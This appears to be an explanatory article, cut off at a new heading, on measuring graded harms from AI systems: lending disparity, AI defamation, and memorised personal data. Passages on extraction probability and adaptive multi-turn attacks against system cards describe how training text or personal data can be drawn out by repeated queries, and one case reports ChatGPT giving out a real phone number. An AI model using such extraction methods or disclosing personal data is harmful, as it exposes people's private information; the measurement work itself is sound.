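# Measuring graded harms in AI outputs: disparity, falsehood and memorised personal data

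## Harms that come in degrees, and how a rate is measured

An AI system's output can harm people, whether it is a refusal of credit, a sentence about a named person, or somebody's phone number. Many of these harms are graded, meaning that they come in degrees and are described by a rate, a gap, a probability or a severity. For example, a credit model may approve two groups of applicants at nearly the same rate or at very different rates, and a chatbot may give a false answer to one question in ten or one in a thousand. Anyone measuring a graded harm has to decide what to count, over which inputs, and what to compare the count with, and two careful testers who decide differently can publish very different figures for the same model.

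In an invented example, a lender's model decides 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 600 from the first and 450 from the second. The selection rates (the share of each group that gets the favourable decision) are 60% and 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points. A single refused application from the second group can't show this gap, because the gap is a difference between two rates, each calculated over many decisions. That applicant may have had little income and a poor repayment record, and the refusal may be one that any lender would have made.

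A false statement about a person is different because a reader can find and check it in a single output. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, is suing Google over statements its AI tools generated about him, which he says are false. Google lost its bid to escape the case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses the suit's unusual theory for proving "actual malice", which in American libel law means that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Neither falsity nor actual malice depends on how often the tools invent facts about people in general, and the statements about Starbuck, even if all of them are false, give almost no information about that rate.

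In the third case, Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused. ChatGPT gave a real number that he had used for many years but has since given up. It had apparently found the number in a PDF of a public-records request he made in 2016. This was a disclosure of personal data, but the number seems to have come from a search tool, so the case is not evidence of memorisation, in which the model itself has stored a particular training text. Memorisation can be measured as the probability that a model will reproduce such a text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave Pythia 12B, an openly available language model, the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data (a token is a word or a piece of one).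 Under a common setting, the model had a 16.2% chance of continuing with exactly the next 50. That probability is specific to the text, model and setting, and does not depend on whether anyone ever types the prompt.

Security vulnerabilities are simpler to prove than graded harms, because one working demonstration is enough. If someone gains control of a server by sending it a crafted file, the vulnerability is real even if a thousand earlier attempts failed. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, distinguish a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, from a flaw, which is model behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of the design. Their example is a spam filter, which is expected to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is therefore of little use, and even thousands may change nothing, but a repeatable way to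 get past the filter is worth reporting at once. They place incidents on a spectrum from errors a developer cannot accept even once to errors that matter only in aggregate, across billions of data points. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) adds that flaws are often discovered only after millions of people are using a model.

### The quantity, the sample and the choice of inputs

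An estimand is the true quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate, such as the share of false answers among all those a chatbot gives in a month. Nobody can check all of those answers. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the basic procedure, in which an evaluator takes some inputs, draws an answer from the model for each, and infers the estimand from that sample. A human or machine grader has to label each answer, and graders make errors of their own.

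It is easy to leave the estimand, the quantity being estimated, vague. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical guide to AI evaluation in February 2026. *New Report*, NIST's announcement summarising the guide, points out that a single accuracy score may be an estimate of either the model's accuracy on a fixed list of test questions or its accuracy on the whole population of similar questions from which the list is a sample. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but the second is more uncertain because the test-writer could have picked other questions. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed list but not on the wider population. For graded harms, the wider population is nearly always the one that matters, because users won't be entering the test questions.

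A measured rate depends on which inputs the evaluator samples. An evaluator can sample what ordinary people send or look for the inputs most likely to bring out the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that family of models, reports both kinds of rate. On a set of difficult conversations, which OpenAI built around cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally, GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed output in 5.2% of the sexual-content cases. To estimate the rate in typical use, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that about 0.07% of replies would contain disallowed sexual content. Both figures are sound for their intended purposes, and the first is about seventy times the second, although the two categories may not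 match exactly.

The typical rate and the worst case measure different things, and neither can replace the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the difficult set are not representative of average traffic. Someone estimating how many users will get a harmful reply this week needs the typical rate, while someone worried about a determined person with plenty of time needs the worst case. The worst case depends on how much effort that person makes. In one of the tests on GPT-6 Astra, attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Such tests find only the worst inputs that the testers or their software thought of, and worse ones may exist.

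### Why the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time

A language model does not produce a reply directly. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The model then repeats the process with that token added to the text. In the most common rule the probability of token *v* is

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{y(u)/T}}$$

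where $y(v)$ is the score and $T$, the temperature, sets how much chance enters. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and as the temperature falls towards zero the first token wins every time. Developers usually run their products with some chance left in, which makes for more varied text. The price is that one bad reply does not show that a prompt always fails, and one good reply does not show that it is safe.

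The Pythia case shows what a single run can miss. Hayes and colleagues first ran the model with random sampling switched off, so that it always took the most likely token. It reproduced 36 tokens of the training text correctly, but it ranked the right next token second, so it took the wrong one and diverged from the text. A yes-or-no test based on that run would have recorded that the text could not be extracted. With sampling switched on, the model sometimes took the second-ranked token and then easily reproduced the rest of the passage. The 16.2% is the product of the probabilities at all 50 steps, equivalent to an average of roughly 96.4% per token.

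This kind of variation is a property of the system, so more testing won't reduce it, though it will reduce uncertainty about the estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses repeated runs of the same task to measure how erratic the system is, and confidence intervals to show how far the estimate may be off. An average score doesn't show how much a system varies between runs. NIST describes two sets of test problems on which a group of models scored about 83%. On one, which asks about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and the differences were between questions. On the other, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, the models were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

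### The interval around a rate

Say that an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from typical use, takes one reply to each, and finds 20 bad ones. The estimated rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. Another draw of 1,000 prompts might have given 14 bad replies or 27, and a 95% confidence interval conveys that spread. The evaluator computes it by a method which, over many repetitions of the whole exercise, would produce an interval containing the true rate about 95% of the time. One good method for rates is the Wilson interval:

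$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, 0.02, $n$ is 1,000, and $z$ is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The numerator is 0.0219 plus or minus 0.0089 and the denominator is 1.0038, so the interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. It extends further above 2% than below, as it should, because a rate cannot fall below zero. The shortcut in many textbooks, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a similar interval, 1.1% to 2.9%. But if the evaluator finds no bad replies, the shortcut gives an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that 1,000 clean replies prove the harm impossible. The Wilson interval in that case runs from zero to about 0.4%.

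Quadrupling the sample, with 80 bad replies in 4,000, only halves the width of the interval, to between 1.6% and 2.5%. The calculation assumes that the 1,000 replies are independent draws. If the evaluator instead ran 100 prompts ten times each, and every run of a given prompt produced the same result, the test would contain only 100 independent observations. The rate would still be 2%, but the correct interval would run from about 0.6% to 7%.

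### At least once in many tries

For some harms the rate per query is not the figure that people care about. A person whose phone number is in a model's training data may want to know whether anyone will ever get it out. If a query produces the number with probability $p$, it fails to do so with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent queries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

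$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A thousand tries yield one success on average, but the chance of at least one is below 100% because some runs contain two or three successes and a little over a third contain none. Hayes and colleagues also solve the formula for the number of queries. A 95% chance of seeing the text at least once takes 2,995 queries at a probability of 0.001, and 17 at 16.2%, the probability for the Pythia passage. They note that repeated guessing is useful to an attacker because phone and credit card numbers can often be verified by other means.

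In practice, each prompt has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and replace the power in the formula with a product over the different queries, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. The spread of these probabilities matters as much as their average. For example, two models could both have an average failure rate of 2%. In the first, every prompt fails 2% of the time. In the second, one prompt in fifty always fails and the rest never do. A test with one reply per prompt cannot distinguish them. Yet a user who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one bad reply from the first model and only a 2% chance from the second. According to Jones and colleagues, much of the risk in real use often comes from the few queries with the highest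 probabilities.

The same arithmetic explains why small tests miss rare harms. Jones and colleagues write that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed systems receive billions a day. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. At that rate, a random test of 1,000 turns would contain no violations about 92% of the time, while a million turns would contain about 86.

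### Baselines and cut-offs

A measured value is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the value to expect if the harm were absent. For the lender, the baseline is a gap of zero, give or take chance variation. Two groups of 1,000 applicants with the same true approval rate would still differ by up to about 4.4 points in 95 samples out of 100, so a gap of 15 points is well beyond chance. For memorisation, the baseline is above zero, because a model can complete a stock phrase or a predictable list without having stored any particular copy of it, and researchers have to find out how often that happens. For false statements, the baseline is zero in principle. Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor instead of with a baseline of this kind. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase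 of 40%. Such a comparison shows whether the harm is getting worse, but not how much there was to begin with.

OpenAI judged that the model still met its "safety bar". Such a bar is a cut-off between pass and fail on a graded measure that someone has to choose, since no formula determines it. Hayes and colleagues deliberately prescribe no cut-off for extraction, because a risk one might accept for a generic phrase may be intolerable for personal information. They do suggest reasoning from the number of queries an attacker can make. If a provider limits each user to 50 queries, a text with a 0.001 probability of extraction per query has about a 5% chance of being extracted by any one user who tries. The chance that at least one user extracts it rises quickly as more users try.

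Whoever sets a cut-off also has to say whether the estimate or the whole confidence interval must fall below it. If the limit for bad replies is 3%, a model with 20 bad replies in 1,000 passes on the estimate, which is 2%, but fails on the interval, which reaches 3.1%. A model with 80 bad replies in 4,000 has the same 2% rate but passes either way, because the larger sample gives a narrower interval.

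## Measuring group disparity in recorded decisions, with credit as the example

A lender that wants to know whether its model treats two groups differently already holds most of the evidence. Its records show what each applicant submitted, the model's score and the decision, along with the repayment history of each loan it made. To measure a disparity, an auditor sorts these records by group and compares some figure between the groups. However, the records often don't include the applicant's group, and comparing different figures sometimes leads to opposite conclusions.

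### What the records contain

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires lenders to report their mortgage applications along with the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, and these reports form the largest public collection of credit decisions in the United States. The FFIEC (2026), a council of US bank regulators, published the 2025 records from 4,782 institutions. According to *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), lenders in 2023 denied 16.6% of Black applicants for a conventional home-purchase loan, 12.0% of Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants.

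A denial rate usually leaves out people who withdrew or never finished applying. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, followed more than 37 million applications and found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than White borrowers to have an incomplete application. If some lenders give Black applicants less help with the paperwork, an audit of denials will not show it.

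The choice of categories can also affect a fairness verdict. When an applicant and co-applicant differ in sex, race or ethnicity, HMDA's summary fields put the application in a "Joint" category, which describes an application rather than a person. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models at different levels of numerical precision to see whether their fairness verdicts changed. For mortgages, some verdicts changed between pass and fail, and every change involved the Joint category. When the comparison included only men and women, one of the language models had a gap in error rates of between 2 and 3 percentage points at both precisions and passed every time.

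### Guessing an applicant's race

US law stops lenders outside the mortgage market from collecting an applicant's race, so auditors guess it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of health research and combines a surname with an address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the calculation. For a person with surname *s* living in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

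$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

Here $P(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, taken from census tables, and $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and an applicant with that surname lives in an area with 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its White residents. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives a Black-to-White ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 27%. The auditor can then assign the applicant to the likelier group, or count them as 0.27 of a Black applicant and 0.73 of a White one.

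The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. It also relies on incomplete census data. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many rarer minority names, so the errors affect some groups more than others. On Florida voter records, BISG misclassifies 15.1% of people, according to *STRATA* (2025). *STRATA* also cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

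In the simplest case, mislabelling applicants' race shrinks the measured gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and that 90% of the applicants labelled White are White and 80% of those labelled Black are Black. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the auditor will measure approval rates of 58.5% and 48%, a gap of 10.5 points instead of 15. But the errors may well be related to the decisions. BISG is likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly White areas, and if these applicants are richer than average, leaving them out of the Black group makes its approval rate look lower than it is.

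When race is not recorded, analysts commonly estimate disparity from the probability that each person belongs to a racial group. They either assign people to a group when that probability exceeds a threshold or weight them by it. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites mathematical work showing that these procedures do not in general converge on the true disparity as the sample grows. Even accurate probabilities can produce a wrong estimate. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that the standard procedures assume race has no further connection with the outcome once the analyst knows a person's surname, address and other recorded attributes. A lender that discriminates directly by race would violate that assumption, even though the procedures are used to detect such discrimination.

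### Gaps, ratios and chance

The simplest measures use only the decision. For the lender in the earlier example, with selection rates of 60% and 45%, the difference is 15 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. (A US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.)

The ratio depends heavily on whether one counts approvals or denials. In the 2023 mortgage figures, the Black denial rate was 2.9 times the White rate. If everyone who was not denied counts as approved, the approval rates were 83.4% for Black applicants and 94.2% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.89. The same data therefore give one ratio that sounds alarming and another that would pass a cut-off of 0.8. Reporting both groups' approval rates avoids this problem.

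Many models produce a score, which becomes a decision only when the lender picks a cut-off. Auditors compare groups' scores using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records and found average credit scores in 2020 of 719 for White people and 621 for Black people. If the standard deviation within each group were 100 points (an invented figure), the standardised difference would be 0.98. If the scores in each group also followed a bell curve, a lender that approved everyone above 520 would have an adverse impact ratio of 0.86, which would fall to 0.60 with a cut-off of 620 and 0.32 with a cut-off of 720. The standardised difference would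 be 0.98 at every cut-off, so it is useful for comparing scoring models before anyone has chosen one, but it can't show how many people a particular lender will turn away.

None of these measures shows whether a gap could be luck. For that an auditor can use a test for the difference between two rates:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

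The numerator is the observed gap, and the denominator is its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, calculated as if both groups had the same approval rate $\hat p$. For that lender's 2,000 applications, 1,000 from each group, the pooled rate $\hat p$ is 52.5%, the standard error is 2.2 points, and $z$ is about 6.7. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion samples. Suppose a small lender approves 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from the other. The selection rates, gap and ratio are the same, but the standard error is 15.8 points and $z$ is about 0.95. Two groups with identical approval rates would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

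The small lender's data do not show that it treats the groups equally. The 95% confidence interval for its gap runs from about −16 to +46 points, so the data are compatible with no disparity, a reversed one, or one far worse than the large lender's, whose interval runs from 10.7 to 19.3. With very large samples, even a very small gap can be statistically significant. If a lender approves 60.0% of a million applicants in one group and 59.7% of a million in another, $z$ is 4.3 and the adverse impact ratio is 0.995. That gap is almost certainly real, but most people would think it trivial. Significance depends on both the size of the gap and the number of records, so it cannot serve as a measure of the harm.

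For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test their models. Interviewees described measuring disparities with adverse impact ratios and standardised mean differences, and checking whether they were statistically and practically significant. They said regulators had never specified the metrics, and the thresholds for further analysis varied from firm to firm.

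### Measures that take repayment into account

A selection rate does not reflect whether applicants would have repaid. Other measures use that outcome and treat the model as a test for future default, so a "positive" is an applicant the model flags as too risky. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be repayers whom the model refuses. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of future defaulters whom it approves. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Calibration within groups applies to scores. It requires, for example, that among applicants to whom the model gives a 20% chance of default, about 20% of each group do default. Calibration has the advantage of not depending on any cut-off, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes.

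All of these are harder to measure with real credit decisions, because a lender rarely finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Auditors have to rely on the loans lenders made, or on whether refused applicants repaid their other debts.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned criminal justice. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable White defendants to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were correct and that, given the data, they had to be. For any group in which a share $p$ would default (or reoffend),

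$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

This follows from the definitions by counting people. The table applies it to two invented groups of 3,000 applicants, with default rates of 20% and 40%, and a model that has the same PPV and FNR in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 600 | 1,200 |
| Would repay | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| Refused, would default | 420 | 840 |
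| Refused, would repay | 280 | 560 |
| FNR | 30% | 30% |
| PPV | 420/700 = 60% | 840/1,400 = 60% |
| FPR | 280/2,400 = 11.7% | 560/1,800 = 31.1% |
| Selection rate | 76.7% | 53.3% |

In both groups, 60% of refusals are correct and the model identifies 70% of future defaulters. Yet a reliable borrower in group B is nearly three times as likely to be refused as one in group A, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.70. With a better model, the lender could lower group B's false-positive rate to group A's 11.7% without missing more defaulters. It would then refuse only 210 of group B's reliable borrowers, and that group's PPV would rise to 840/1,050, or 80%. But refused applicants in group B would then be much riskier than those in group A, and a refused applicant from group A could complain of being held to a stricter standard. For COMPAS, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for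 White defendants, so with equal predictive values some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores in both groups for people who turn out positive, and the same for people who turn out negative. All three can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly.

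The reason takes only a little algebra. Let $x$ be the average predicted risk of people who go on to default and $y$ that of people who repay, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its default rate $p$, so $px + (1-p)y = p$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{y}{1-x} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side is 0.25 for a group with a 20% default rate and 0.67 for one with a 40% rate, so the equation can't hold for both. The exception is a perfect model, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, for which the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model that nearly satisfies all three conditions must be nearly perfect or be applied to groups with nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as to software.

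Since these measures cannot all be satisfied at once, the choice depends on whose complaint should count most. The argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Otherwise, a loan officer who knows the difference has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. The argument for equal error rates is that reliable borrowers have done nothing to deserve a higher chance of refusal than reliable borrowers in another group. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes work that favours error rates for credit because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals have very different costs. Equal selection rates are the hardest to defend as a standard for an accurate risk model, and Chouldechova considers them better suited to jobs and admissions. But they can be checked without repayment data, and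 they show directly who gets credit. They are also the only measure here that does not assume the recorded outcomes are a fair basis for comparison, which matters if the groups' repayment records reflect past mistreatment.

Calibration and balance conflict in real credit scores. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years. The score therefore understates Black borrowers' risk by the standard of calibration. But an earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that Black people also receive lower scores than others with the same future repayment behaviour, so their scores are too low by the standard of balance. Shifting Black borrowers' scores to correct one of these biases would make the other worse.

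This study also shows that guessing people's race can hide a disparity. In 2022 VantageScore, the company behind the score, reported no racial bias in its calibration, but it had guessed race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result, then found the gap when they used individual census records of race. Most of the discrepancy between the two results came from the guessed labels.

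### Differences in risk, and which of them to control for

The usual objection to a raw gap in denial rates is that the groups may differ in their ability to repay. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) tests this on nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, using confidential HMDA records that include credit scores. Lenders denied Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than White applicants. Among applicants with the same recommendation from the government's automated underwriting software, which cannot use race, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points when the comparison also accounted for credit score, debt relative to income, loan size relative to home value, the lender and several other factors.

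Bhutta and colleagues think that even the 2 points overstate unequal treatment. Some lenders are stricter than others with White applicants of the same recorded risk, and the remaining racial gap was largest at the strict lenders and close to zero at the most lenient. That pattern would arise if lenders were reacting to something absent from the records, such as an applicant's cash reserves. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with another result: the race-blind software also rejected Black applicants 1.5 points more often than White applicants with identical records.

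Studies that lack credit scores find much larger gaps. Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, found a gap of 7.8 percentage points after controls in the public records of more than 30 million home-purchase applications. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) grouped applicants by financial profile and found one group in which lenders denied 44.8% of Black and 20.3% of White applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.69. Applicants in that group had broadly similar income, debt and home equity, but their credit scores could still have differed widely. Bhutta and colleagues found that the average score was over 40 points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, so some of the gap measured without scores will reflect credit history. The samples also differ in other ways, so credit scores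 may not explain the whole difference between 7.8 and 2 percentage points.

But adding controls can also hide the disparity an auditor is looking for. Where an applicant lives may help predict repayment, but *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes ZIP code as a strong proxy for race. An audit that compared applicants only with their neighbours would not detect a lender turning down whole Black neighbourhoods. Even controlling for the ratio of debt to income could hide disparity. If loan officers help White applicants document all their earnings but don't do the same for Black applicants, the ratio will make the Black applicants look riskier than they are. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this with survey data and found no sign of it.

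It is reasonable to control for a variable if it predicts repayment in its own right and the lender's own conduct could not have produced it. A credit score mostly meets both conditions, since it is based on records that others keep of the borrower's bills and debts. It may still reflect discrimination elsewhere, for example if an employer's discrimination against a worker led to missed payments. Bhutta and colleagues deliberately exclude such harms because they are asking whether lenders add to them. The raw gap is more relevant to the question of why fewer Black families own homes.

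Controls can also hide disparity when an algorithm makes the decisions. If race is not an input to the model and the auditor controls for every input, the remaining racial gap is zero by construction, even if the model's risk estimates for one group are badly wrong. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing profit. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on loans to every group, so an unusually profitable group is probably paying too much. Default rates are a less reliable test because they can differ between groups even when the lender applies the same rule to everyone. If a lender approves all applicants whose risk of default is below 10%, and those approved mostly have a risk of 2% in one group and 8% in another, the second group will default more often.

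Coots and colleagues applied their test to 79,251 personal loans from a large US online lending platform that fully automated its approvals and pricing. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers and men therefore got favourable terms and women overpaid. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs. This substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women.

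Adding race and gender to the substitute model fixed the calibration, but US law forbids lenders to do that. It would also have cut the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points, so a correction that is fair by one measure would have made the model less fair by another. The audit relied on guessed labels. It also covers only pricing, so a lender that rejected minority applicants at random and charged fair prices to the rest would pass.

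### Whether machine learning widens the gaps

Lenders have used statistical scores for decades, and more flexible models could make disparities worse. In the first well-known study of this question, *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages with a traditional model and with machine learning, then examined whose predicted risk fell when the lender switched. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to see theirs fall. A flexible model could have this effect by predicting race from other inputs, or by fitting the true relationship between those inputs and default more closely. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the effect to the closer fit. In their simulated credit market, the switch increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups. The effect on denials seems to have been different, since Bhutta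 and colleagues cite the same work as showing that better models could slightly narrow the gap in denials.

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* summarises a more recent study of a large UK credit dataset, in which machine learning predicted default more accurately without systematically worsening fairness between groups. The disparities there may be due more to the structure of credit data than to the complexity of the model. But when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, examined credit card lenders, it found that some of their scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), the way the lenders had built or used the models seemed to be partly responsible. The regulator gave no figures, so the size of the disparities is unclear.

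### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If the way a lender builds its model affects the gap, a different model might narrow it. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) explains that a prediction task often has a large set of models with about the same accuracy, called the Rashomon set, and that these models can differ substantially in fairness. Because accuracy is an average, two models can classify the obvious cases the same way and the borderline ones differently, making the same number of mistakes but about different people. In an invented example, one model relies heavily on the length of an applicant's credit history and another on rent payments. Both classify 82% of past borrowers correctly. With equally strict cut-offs, the first approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, and the second approves 59% and 52%. Switching to the second model raises the adverse impact ratio from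 0.75 to 0.88 without reducing accuracy.

A lender that ignores fairness when choosing from this set may end up with a model that is significantly more discriminatory than the best available, a risk that *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes for models picked at random. A lender can often defend a disparity by showing that its model serves a business need, but *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that this defence may fail if someone can point to an alternative that serves the need with less disparity.

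How hard lenders look varies a great deal. Most of the practitioners who described their searches to Black and colleagues used "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. This tries only as many alternatives as there are inputs, and it misses combinations. A few firms generate thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original. The CFPB's examiners did something similar with free, automated tools, keeping the lenders' own type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the card lenders' models that they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully with comparable predictive performance. (The CFPB has since removed liability for unintended disparities from its main credit regulation.)

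When a lender picks the fairest of thousands of candidates, chance affects each measured gap and is likely to have favoured the smallest one more than most. The lender should therefore measure the chosen candidate again on applications not used in the search, and expect some of the improvement to disappear.

Lenders differ on how much accuracy they will give up for a model with a smaller disparity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists several common rules. Some lenders accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the original model, some accept one within the original's confidence interval, and some accept any that beats the model they used before. Others accept no loss. One person Black and colleagues interviewed described modellers who refused to consider an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure of predictive power because the original scored 0.50.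 The same interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it, and asked why they shouldn't accept the same loss to reduce disparity.

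## Measuring disparity by changing only the applicant's identity, with hiring as the example

Decision records can show that one group fares worse than another, but often not why, as with the last 2 points of the mortgage gap that Bhutta and colleagues measured. A paired test is an experiment in which the tester submits two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compares the decisions. If the decisions differ in the same direction over enough pairs, that sign must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

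### From fictitious résumés to language models

Researchers in Britain were sending employers matched fictitious applications by 1970. In the best-known American study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in reply to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used birth certificates to find first names much more common among one race than the other, and dropped any that people in a street survey did not readily associate with that race. They then randomly assigned each résumé a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a Black-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight more years of experience.

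Bertrand and Mullainathan also compared callbacks for each advertisement. Employers treated the two groups equally in 1,166 of 1,323 cases, nearly always by calling none of the fictitious applicants. In the other 157, they favoured the White names 111 times and the Black names 46 times.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. Kline and colleagues sent each company hundreds of applications so could also compare employers, and they estimated that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the shortfall in contacts to Black applicants. Men and women had equal contact rates on average, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured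 women.

In both studies, researchers assigned names at random to differing résumés and relied on the large number of résumés to even out the differences, because sending an employer two identical work histories under different names would have looked suspicious. Language models are easier to test because they normally judge each request without memory of the last one, so a tester can submit the same résumé under two names.

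### Fourteen models and one changed name

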